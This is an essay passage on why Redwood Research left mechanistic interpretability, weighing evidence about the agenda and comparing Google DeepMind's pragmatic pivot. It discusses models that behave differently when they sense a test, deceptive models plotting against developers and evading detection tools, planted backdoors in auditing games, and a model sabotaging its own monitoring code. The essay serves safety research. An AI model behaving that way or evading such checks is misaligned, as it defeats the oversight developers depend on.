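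Greenblatt also concludes that without very good benchmarks, it is hard to show that a complicated method outperforms a simple one. If every available test is easy, simple methods will solve it and complicated ones will look like wasted effort, even if they would help on harder problems. He and Shlegeris therefore focused more on finding good benchmarks before developing methods. The backdoor project and the tampering benchmark may both have been too easy in this sense, which limits what Greenblatt and Shlegeris's own comparisons can prove.

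Meanwhile, developers have begun to include interpretability work in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In the best example, Anthropic dealt with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, by intervening on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals during testing. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

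The method, activation steering, needs only a little arithmetic. Researchers collect activations from prompts that have some property and from similar prompts that lack it, and compute

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it).

While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream to strengthen the property, or subtract one to weaken it. If v captures the difference between noticing a test and not noticing one, subtracting it should make the model act more as if the situation were real. They can then repeat the test to see whether the behaviour gets worse.

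*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering was more effective in this work than complex methods. This is one of the clearest cases in which access to internals helped with a practical safety problem. A developer limited to inputs and outputs could try to make the tests more realistic, but couldn't directly weaken the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Yet steering didn't require anyone to explain how the model recognises a test, or which heads and MLPs are involved. The case therefore supports Redwood's decision to stop tracing circuits, but also shows why giving up on internals altogether would have been a mistake.

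Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since drawn a similar conclusion about its own work. The team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are present-day problems chosen to resemble the ones that matter later, and it accepts methods unrelated to mechanistic interpretability. Redwood had made much the same change nearly three years earlier. The two groups didn't reach this view fully independently, because Nanda had debated these questions with Shlegeris and Greenblatt in 2023, but his team had invested heavily in the field and had little to gain from conceding the point.

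Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more positive, describing an incredible pace of technical innovation and a rapidly growing number of success stories, while acknowledging that interpretability researchers are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. However, a success counts against Redwood's objection only if a simpler method would have done worse.

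The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue had asked for this comparison. They were willing to see the field subsidised for a while even if its methods weren't yet competitive, which one of them called "industrial policy", but they wanted researchers to try other methods seriously and report which worked best. In one test they discussed, researchers would explain why a chat model refuses certain requests, then use the explanation to write innocent-looking requests that the model strongly refuses. In another, someone would train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains faulty code, and others would try to discover this from the model's internals. In either test, a good prediction would show that the explanation was useful, whatever percentage of the performance it recovered.

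### Checking that a model is not deceptive

Redwood's claim about easier approaches is weakest for the use that had attracted it to interpretability, which was checking that a model isn't plotting against its developer. Behavioural tests and probes can both fail at this. If no easy method can do it, the fact that easy methods work for other tasks isn't much of a reason to stop looking for a harder method.

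The sceptical side of the dialogue thought mechanistic interpretability probably wouldn't be enough either. A partial explanation could miss the model's plotting, and even if researchers rewrote the entire model as a huge program with understandable variables, its parts might interact in ways nobody foresaw. The sceptics therefore doubted that such evidence would ever change their odds of deception by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well.

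The effect of a factor of ten follows from the usual rule for updating on evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is deceptive, or odds of 1 to 4. A favourable result that is ten times as likely from an honest model as from a deceptive one changes the odds to 1 to 40, or a chance of about 2.4%. This would be a major improvement and well worth the effort, but it wouldn't justify trusting the model without other precautions.

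It would also be hard to tell how strong the evidence was. Researchers would have to test their tools on models deliberately made deceptive. If the builders could use only simple training methods, the deception might be much easier to find than deception that arose naturally. If they could use any method, they might tailor the deception to evade tools that would have caught a naturally deceptive model. The sceptics saw no good way to set the rules between these extremes.

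Finding evidence of deception could be much easier than ruling it out. The sceptics thought that successful interpretability might produce extremely good adversarial examples, inputs that cause a model to reveal its intentions by trying to take control. Interpretability would have to compete with other methods that use model internals here too.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay Nanda published in May 2025, adds that besides detecting deception, a developer may need to convince other people that its model is deceptive, or to use a model safely after discovering that it is. The commenter thinks interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either goal, so it is a worse target for research. The second goal is particularly important if a developer under commercial pressure decides to keep using a model it doesn't trust.

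### Redwood's strengths and its loss of staff

Shlegeris's last reason for leaving is that ambitious interpretability made no use of one of Redwood's skills. He and Greenblatt like to start from a detailed picture of how AI development will go and work back to what would help. They are most interested in a reckless developer that is moving quickly and can spare little for safety. If ambitious interpretability succeeded completely, there would be no messy compromises to plan for.

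He now thinks that Redwood should have skipped interpretability and thought harder about the future instead. But he also thinks Redwood could have done interpretability better by working like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting, answering simple questions and reporting the results. Greenblatt thinks the work went wrong because Redwood's staff were not very good researchers at the time, with poor instincts about how to prioritise and when to give up. If he is right, some of Redwood's disappointment came from the way it worked and would have happened in another field too.

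Redwood shrank as its confidence in the research fell. It started in mid-2021 with about six people and planned to double its technical staff every six months. In 2022 it reached about 20 people, including many interns and part-timers. Some who were especially keen on interpretability left when the leaders lost faith in it. In other cases Shlegeris wanted people to leave, or told them that staying would be difficult. The adversarial training staff left too, and the tampering project didn't make good use of the people who joined it. By the time Redwood finished its next major paper, in late 2023, it had four full-time employees.

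That paper was about AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing disasters even if they are trying to. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this work suited them much better than interpretability. The main project took about four months. Their success with control doesn't prove that interpretability was a bad choice, and Shlegeris suspects they were also lucky in the problem they picked. He also believes Redwood might have developed quite differently if either of two experienced researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, had accepted an offer to join.

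The two men didn't conclude that everyone should stop. In the 2023 dialogue, the sceptics still called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources, and in the podcast Shlegeris says he considers the research worthwhile for reasons other than the original ones. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has become too cautious. He worries that AI safety researchers now split their time between a few popular ambitious ideas and many modest projects, and that hardly anyone tries new ambitious ideas.

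## What the departure says about the agenda's prospects

Outsiders soon began to treat Redwood's exit as evidence about interpretability itself. In August 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claimed that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. It suggested that Redwood had stopped for this reason, which was a fair guess at one of Redwood's reasons. But whether the exit is evidence that the field is unpromising depends on which kind of interpretability Redwood had tried, and whether Redwood would have continued if that kind had been promising.

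### Three agendas with one name

People use "mechanistic interpretability" for at least three different undertakings.

| Agenda | What success would be | What Redwood did |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering whole models | A faithful, readable account of everything a network computes | Never tried it |
| Explaining single behaviours | A complete account of how a model does one thing | Most of its interpretability work in 2022, including REMIX |
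| Building partial tools | A better result on a practical task than people get without the tool | Some projects in 2023, on backdoors and measurement tampering |

Redwood's departure counts most directly against trying to explain single behaviours, since Redwood spent its time on that. In particular, it counts against the 2022 version of this agenda, in which researchers studied small models and broke them down into attention heads and MLPs. Most of the work with sparse autoencoders came later.

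The departure counts against reverse-engineering whole models only indirectly. A readable account of a whole model would have to explain how it chooses between "is" and "was", so anyone who can't explain that choice can't explain the whole model. But better units of analysis might make both jobs easier. A commenter on the December 2023 dialogue raised a different doubt, asking how anyone would work upward from a complete catalogue of a Gothic cathedral's stone blocks, beams, hinges and pieces of coloured glass to the building itself. This problem would remain even if researchers' descriptions of circuits were all correct.

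Redwood's departure hardly counts against partial tools. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptic who spoke first aimed the criticism at "bottom-up or substantial reverse engineering style interp", which excludes most partial tools. Redwood later stopped working mainly on model internals after finding an approach it preferred, not after showing that tools based on them fail. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt tell it, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy suggested spending the last 20 minutes of a meeting on what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt kept working on the question for months. He noticed that nearly all the promising methods he could describe clearly would prevent an AI from doing something, detect it if it did, or set up checks and balances. Redwood's research on AI control grew out of this work.

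### Would Redwood have stayed if the agenda had been promising?

A laboratory that leaves every field after a year gives no information about any of them. How much an exit shows depends on how much more likely it was if the agenda was bad:

odds after the exit = odds before × P(exit if promising) / P(exit if unpromising).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that explaining single behaviours is a promising route to safer AI. If it is unpromising, there is a 90% chance that Redwood leaves. If it is promising, Redwood always leaves when its own team makes no visible progress, and still leaves 20% of the time when the team does make progress, perhaps because something else suits it better.

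If the team has an even chance of making progress on a promising agenda, the probability that it leaves anyway is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The reader's odds that the agenda is promising then fall from 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, to 0.67 × 0.6/0.9, or about 0.44, which lowers the probability from 40% to 31%.

| Chance of visible progress on a promising agenda | Chance of leaving it anyway | Reader's belief after the exit |
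|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 17% |
| 50% | 60% | 31% |
| 12.5% | 90% | 40% |

Redwood's exit is bad news for the agenda if its team was very capable, but uninformative if the team would probably have failed even if the agenda were sound. So if Redwood was badly equipped for this research, its exit is weak evidence against the research. Shlegeris's claim that Redwood's strengths lay elsewhere also weakens the evidence, because it makes the 20% larger.

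Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who has already become more pessimistic because of the causal scrubbing scores and the "is"/"was" study shouldn't become more so on hearing that Redwood acted on those results. Beyond them, the exit is evidence about what Redwood saw but never published, which was a good deal. Some of the people behind the anonymous critique of March 2023 had seen part of the unpublished research and thought it generally worse than the published work. So Redwood probably didn't have a great unpublished success when it left. But if the unpublished research was bad, it doesn't tell us much about what better research on the same questions would have found.

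### The critics' explanation

The anonymous critics mostly attributed Redwood's troubles to how the laboratory was run. They complained mainly that it had few senior machine learning researchers and had let some of its more experienced staff go. They said its most experienced researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which gave them about as much experience as a new PhD graduate. Shlegeris had spent three years as a software engineer and two at MIRI, whose research was quite different from modern machine learning. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley, had much more experience but advised only part-time.

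The critics thought this shortage helped cause two needlessly disruptive changes of direction, with several people losing their jobs each time. They credited Redwood with being willing to drop an agenda, since many academic labs get stuck with a poor one. But they thought it would have chosen better if it had consulted more people, and more senior ones, before hiring for each project. In a follow-up comment, they estimated that 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone to scaling up projects such as REMIX before it had an agenda it was confident in.

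The critics had also gathered from conversations that many REMIX projects got too little mentorship and failed in predictable, preventable ways. By then Redwood didn't intend to pursue this research for more than another six months. They therefore questioned whether the programme had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

The critics were impressed by the indirect object study but thought it no better than two other studies. One, mostly by two independent researchers, was about how a small network learns modular arithmetic. The other, by two PhD students, was about extracting a language model's hidden knowledge. The critics admitted that they had picked these examples from the best work outside Redwood. Redwood had about 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had a similar number of people working on alignment, and the critics doubted that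 Redwood's output was 3.5 times better.

Some of these complaints explain the exit better than others. Thin mentorship may be why so few REMIX projects led to papers, but it can't explain why Redwood's leaders lost confidence in the research, because they had begun to doubt it by the time the residents arrived.

The shortage of senior people is a better explanation, at least of Redwood's surprise. Some researchers who had already written about induction heads guessed the standard account's score roughly right. With someone like that on staff, Redwood might have known from the start how much the account left out, and might have expected less or never entered the field. But an experienced researcher couldn't have raised the score, which depends on the account and the model.

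### Replies from Steinhardt and Redwood

In his public reply to the critics, Steinhardt defended only the adversarial training project. He had advised on its later stages, so he knew the work well and wasn't a neutral judge.

His general objection was that the critics' way of evaluating research would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. Once a project has failed, someone can always tell a convincing story about why it was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected failure. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem and handled it badly. It had pursued two ambitious goals at once when it cared mainly about one of them. After its first paper, it spent some months trying several simpler versions of the problem before giving up, when one or two months should have been enough. Part of the delay came from not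 knowing the literature, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on a standard issue.

He also disagreed about Shlegeris, whom he considered a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning PhDs. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than them at experiments but very strong on concepts. Some of the critics changed their view of Shlegeris as a result. They also agreed that the problem had been worth choosing and said they hadn't meant to suggest otherwise.

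Steinhardt seems to have thought well of interpretability. One of the better outcomes he imagined, writing while Redwood was leaving the field, was that it would have "just pivoted to interpretability faster". His point about hindsight still applies to REMIX. A good agenda can easily look hopeless after its first year, which is another reason to put the probability of leaving a promising agenda fairly high.

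Redwood saw the critique in draft and sent corrections. After publication, its chief executive, Nate Thomas, thanked the critics in the comments. According to the critics, he mentioned that Karnofsky and Cotra had both raised the subject of scaling, and he now saw the growth as an error. Redwood also told the critics that it considered causal scrubbing more significant than the papers they had chosen. The critics agreed that it was much more novel and that the problem was important, but weren't sure it would lead to a workable solution.

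Redwood accepted the criticism of its growth, and Shlegeris has since called the plan to double the technical staff every six months foolish. Neither Redwood nor its critics said much about whether circuits were worth studying.

### Redwood's account of its own mistakes

Looking back in 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt judged the research itself more harshly than the critics had. Greenblatt said Redwood had spent a lot of its time developing methods and then testing them a little, when it could have started from questions and found methods as it needed them. This fairly describes causal scrubbing, which came with two case studies, and the work on cumulants, the interaction terms Greenblatt used on "is" and "was".

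In hindsight, Shlegeris would have looked for the simplest experiments that, absurdly, nobody had yet run, and done them in order of difficulty. Instead, he told the team behind the indirect object study to find the biggest circuit ever. That instruction was good for producing an impressive paper, but less good for finding out what language models are usually like.

Infrastructure also took up a lot of time. Greenblatt says he spent too long getting software to work for the cumulants and then couldn't push the method very far. When the calculations began to require too much compute, Redwood, according to Shlegeris, "just decided to go headlong through them" instead of doing something easier, and a laboratory of this size can't do that often.

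Shlegeris also regrets favouring big projects over small ones. He says this about adversarial training, where he wishes Redwood had assumed its first paper would go badly and chosen a month-long project, but the advice would have suited the interpretability work just as well. He remembers strong pressure to look competent, partly because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits, and a laboratory under that pressure is unlikely to start with something small and expendable.

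It is hard to tell whether these habits or the subject caused the failure, because Redwood changed both at about the same time. For its first control paper, Greenblatt wrote whatever code would run the experiment, and Shlegeris describes the result as in many ways atrocious. Two or three people did nearly everything and finished in about four months. One possible explanation is that control is an easier subject.

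But Redwood's next big control paper took 16 or 17 months. It dealt with AI agents, which take many actions in a row, whereas the AI systems in the first paper had produced a single piece of code. Shlegeris says the project was slow because few people worked on it for much of that time, some were inexperienced, and he had built a poor test setting at the start that nobody fixed until late. Since this project took four times as long as the first, on the same subject and at the same laboratory, the subject can't be the main reason the first went so fast.

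Better habits would probably have helped Redwood reach its conclusions about circuits sooner and publish more along the way, but it is less clear that they would have changed those conclusions. Neither man claims that better habits would have raised the low scores or made the "is"/"was" results tidier. Greenblatt has no strong view on what Redwood should have done, though he says that not doing interpretability may have been pretty reasonable.

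 Neither man claims that better habits would have made the low scores higher or the "is"/"was" results tidier.

### Has Redwood become too cautious?

Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected and now avoids ambitious research. He still believes in some projects and would like someone to attempt them.

One of Greenblatt's suggestions is to decode what he calls neuralese. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable text, but future models might reason at length in vectors that nobody can read. He would like researchers to train a decoder to translate such reasoning, much as a computer can learn to translate between languages without matched examples. People could then ask which options an AI had considered and why it preferred one. He thinks existing mechanistic interpretability is poorly aimed at this because researchers mostly use it to decode behaviours that training has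 drilled into a model. However, few models reason in neuralese yet, so researchers have little to practise on.

Another is a science of generalisation, in which researchers would try to predict how adding a piece of training data would change a model's answer to an unrelated prompt, and score their predictions against what happens. He would also like to know how models make decisions when they pursue goals, without starting from individual heads or neurons.

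Two of these three projects are attempts to understand what goes on inside a model, and they are at least as ambitious as anything Redwood tried in 2022. So Greenblatt hasn't given up on understanding AI systems, but he has given up on building that understanding from the smallest parts up, or at least on spending Redwood's time on it. He hasn't shown that his alternatives would go better. A decoder could produce fluent but wrong translations, so researchers would need some way to check them. Causal scrubbing was supposed to solve that problem for circuits.

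If he is right that Redwood has become too cautious, its continued absence from interpretability is also weaker evidence about the agenda's prospects than its original exit was, because a laboratory that avoids ambitious projects in general would avoid a promising one too.

### Groups that carried on

Plenty of people stayed in the field, including some who knew Redwood's evidence first-hand. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect object study and ACDC and was by then at Google DeepMind, co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 survey of the field's open problems. So did Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, who had helped develop causal scrubbing. Both had seen the low scores and still thought the problems worth working on. But people who leave a field don't usually co-write surveys of its open problems, so the author list can't show how many others drew Redwood's conclusion.

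The test for groups that leave interpretability also applies to those that stay. Anthropic has a large interpretability effort and would probably continue it for some time even if progress were slow, so its persistence is weak evidence that the agenda is promising. Results such as its study of a workspace in Claude are much better evidence.

Greenblatt says that various people at Anthropic have at times talked as if interpretability would probably solve all the safety problems, with other methods as a backup. He finds this very implausible given the field's past rate of progress and how soon many at Anthropic expect powerful AI. He also fears that the company is relying on interpretability without working out what that would require. But he and Shlegeris say that some of the staff, though more hopeful about interpretability than Redwood is, are still far from thinking that it will solve most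 of the problem. They say that others are as annoyed by the optimism as Redwood's leaders are, but keep quiet about it.

This testimony comes from people who had competed with Anthropic for staff and disliked how it presented itself to recruits. It may well be accurate about what they heard, but it isn't a statement of Anthropic's plans, and an outsider can't tell from it how much the company's decisions depend on interpretability succeeding.

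In a 2023 interview for the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda said that the core of interpretability was working out how a single saved copy of a model functions, however slow and laborious that might be. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that Nanda no longer expects to reverse-engineer models fully and sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. Nanda's view had gone from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

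Temperament may explain some of the difference between Nanda and Redwood. Shlegeris thinks that Nanda goes into a field wanting to write papers that show something good happening, and calls this a constructive attitude. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were more inclined to set a goal, such as explaining "is" and "was", and to be annoyed when they couldn't reach it. People who differ in this way could agree on the facts and still make opposite decisions.

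### Did Google DeepMind reach Redwood's view independently?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. This would make Redwood's conclusion much more credible if the team had not had so much contact with Redwood. Nanda had advised REMIX teams and debated the question with Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, and Conmy had come to DeepMind after doing some of his best-known work at Redwood.

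Still, the DeepMind team had its own reasons, some of which Redwood couldn't have had in early 2023. One is the rise of models that reason in writing before they answer. Most circuit methods study how a model produces one token, but these models may produce thousands before answering, each partly random and each affecting what follows. The team says most existing approaches don't carry over to such models. It supervised work on one alternative, which treats each written sentence as a step in the computation. Researchers rerun the model a hundred times from just before a sentence and a hundred times from just after it, then compare how often it answers correctly.

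The team could also draw on several more years of experience, its own and other people's, with tasks on which simple methods did well. Its change of direction is therefore additional evidence, though weaker than if the team had never heard Redwood's arguments.

The two groups' pivots also differed. Both groups think useful work doesn't require a nearly complete explanation of a model, but Redwood made control its main subject, while the DeepMind team still works mostly with model internals. The DeepMind team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but bad at being complete or precise, so it looks for uses that don't require completeness.

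If a model inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it, the developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or merely confused, because the two cases call for very different responses. An investigator can gather evidence about this one incident without proving anything about the rest of the model. The team describes this as aiming for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It also sees some uses for model internals in AI control, the subject Redwood left interpretability to work on. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything a model does, and a closer look at the model's internals could help sort real threats from false alarms.

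DeepMind's change of direction therefore supports Redwood's doubts about reverse-engineering whole models, but not leaving interpretability altogether, since DeepMind's team has chosen to work on partial tools.

### The dispute over shifting goals

Greenblatt thinks the field has quietly lowered its ambitions. He says its goals have shifted hugely, at least compared with what people used to say in public. He points to a post that discusses turning entire models into understandable code, and asks whether people have given up on that goal and, if so, why nobody has said so.

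The post is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah, but warned that it was all his own interpretation of Olah’s views.

According to Hubinger, Olah's ambition for interpretability was something like running a compiler backwards, turning a neural network into code people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the model. Olah contrasted this with most other interpretability work, which only approximated what networks do in particular cases. By that standard, much of what the field now publishes, including most circuits, is approximation of this kind.

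But this was a claim about what was possible. Olah listed four ways interpretability could help with safety, in order of importance, and this was not among them in that form.

1. Developers could audit a model before deploying it, and discard it if it had learned the wrong thing.
2. Researchers could design models deliberately, knowing why they work, instead of by trial and error.
3. People could give a model feedback during training on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer.
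4. People could learn about the world by studying what a model had learned, without ever letting it act. Olah didn't expect this to be competitive.

Auditing, his first choice, has hardly changed. His team was already playing auditing games, in which one researcher might make a network classify any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, and wasn't allowed to look at the network's mistakes. The games that Anthropic's researchers ran years later, which Greenblatt himself cites, have much the same design.

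People now expect audits to be less reliable. Olah's team wanted tools that would catch any problematic behaviour without relying on luck. The DeepMind team no longer aims for anything like that. Greenblatt is right about this, and it matters because a developer can't clear a model with a tool that finds some problems and misses others.

The goal had become more ambitious in another way by the time Redwood took it up. Hubinger's account of auditing required that the AI not be actively trying to deceive the tools. Redwood was drawn by the hope of catching an AI that was plotting against its developers, and such an AI would very likely try to deceive the tools. Some of Redwood's disappointment was therefore with a harder goal than the one at the top of Olah's list.

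The charge that the field quietly moved its goals is fair against its public statements as a whole, but hard to make against particular people. Nanda changed his mind in public, and his team published its reasons. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue guessed that most researchers in the field had never thought their work depended on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, although some said it did when they misunderstood the question. Greenblatt admits that it is unclear what people originally meant.

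Hubinger's post also describes a prediction by Olah that bears on Redwood's results. Olah expected interpretability to get worse and then better as models grew. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. More capable models should have clearer concepts, until they pass roughly human level and their concepts become alien. His evidence came from image recognition, where a stronger network was easier to interpret than a weaker one.

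If this is also true of language models, Redwood did its most discouraging work on models from the worst part of the curve. The models in the "is"/"was" study were tiny, and Olah would have expected the mess of small heuristics that the study found in them. Greenblatt's impression is that larger models are mostly no easier to interpret. The two views imply different results if researchers repeated the study on a much larger model.
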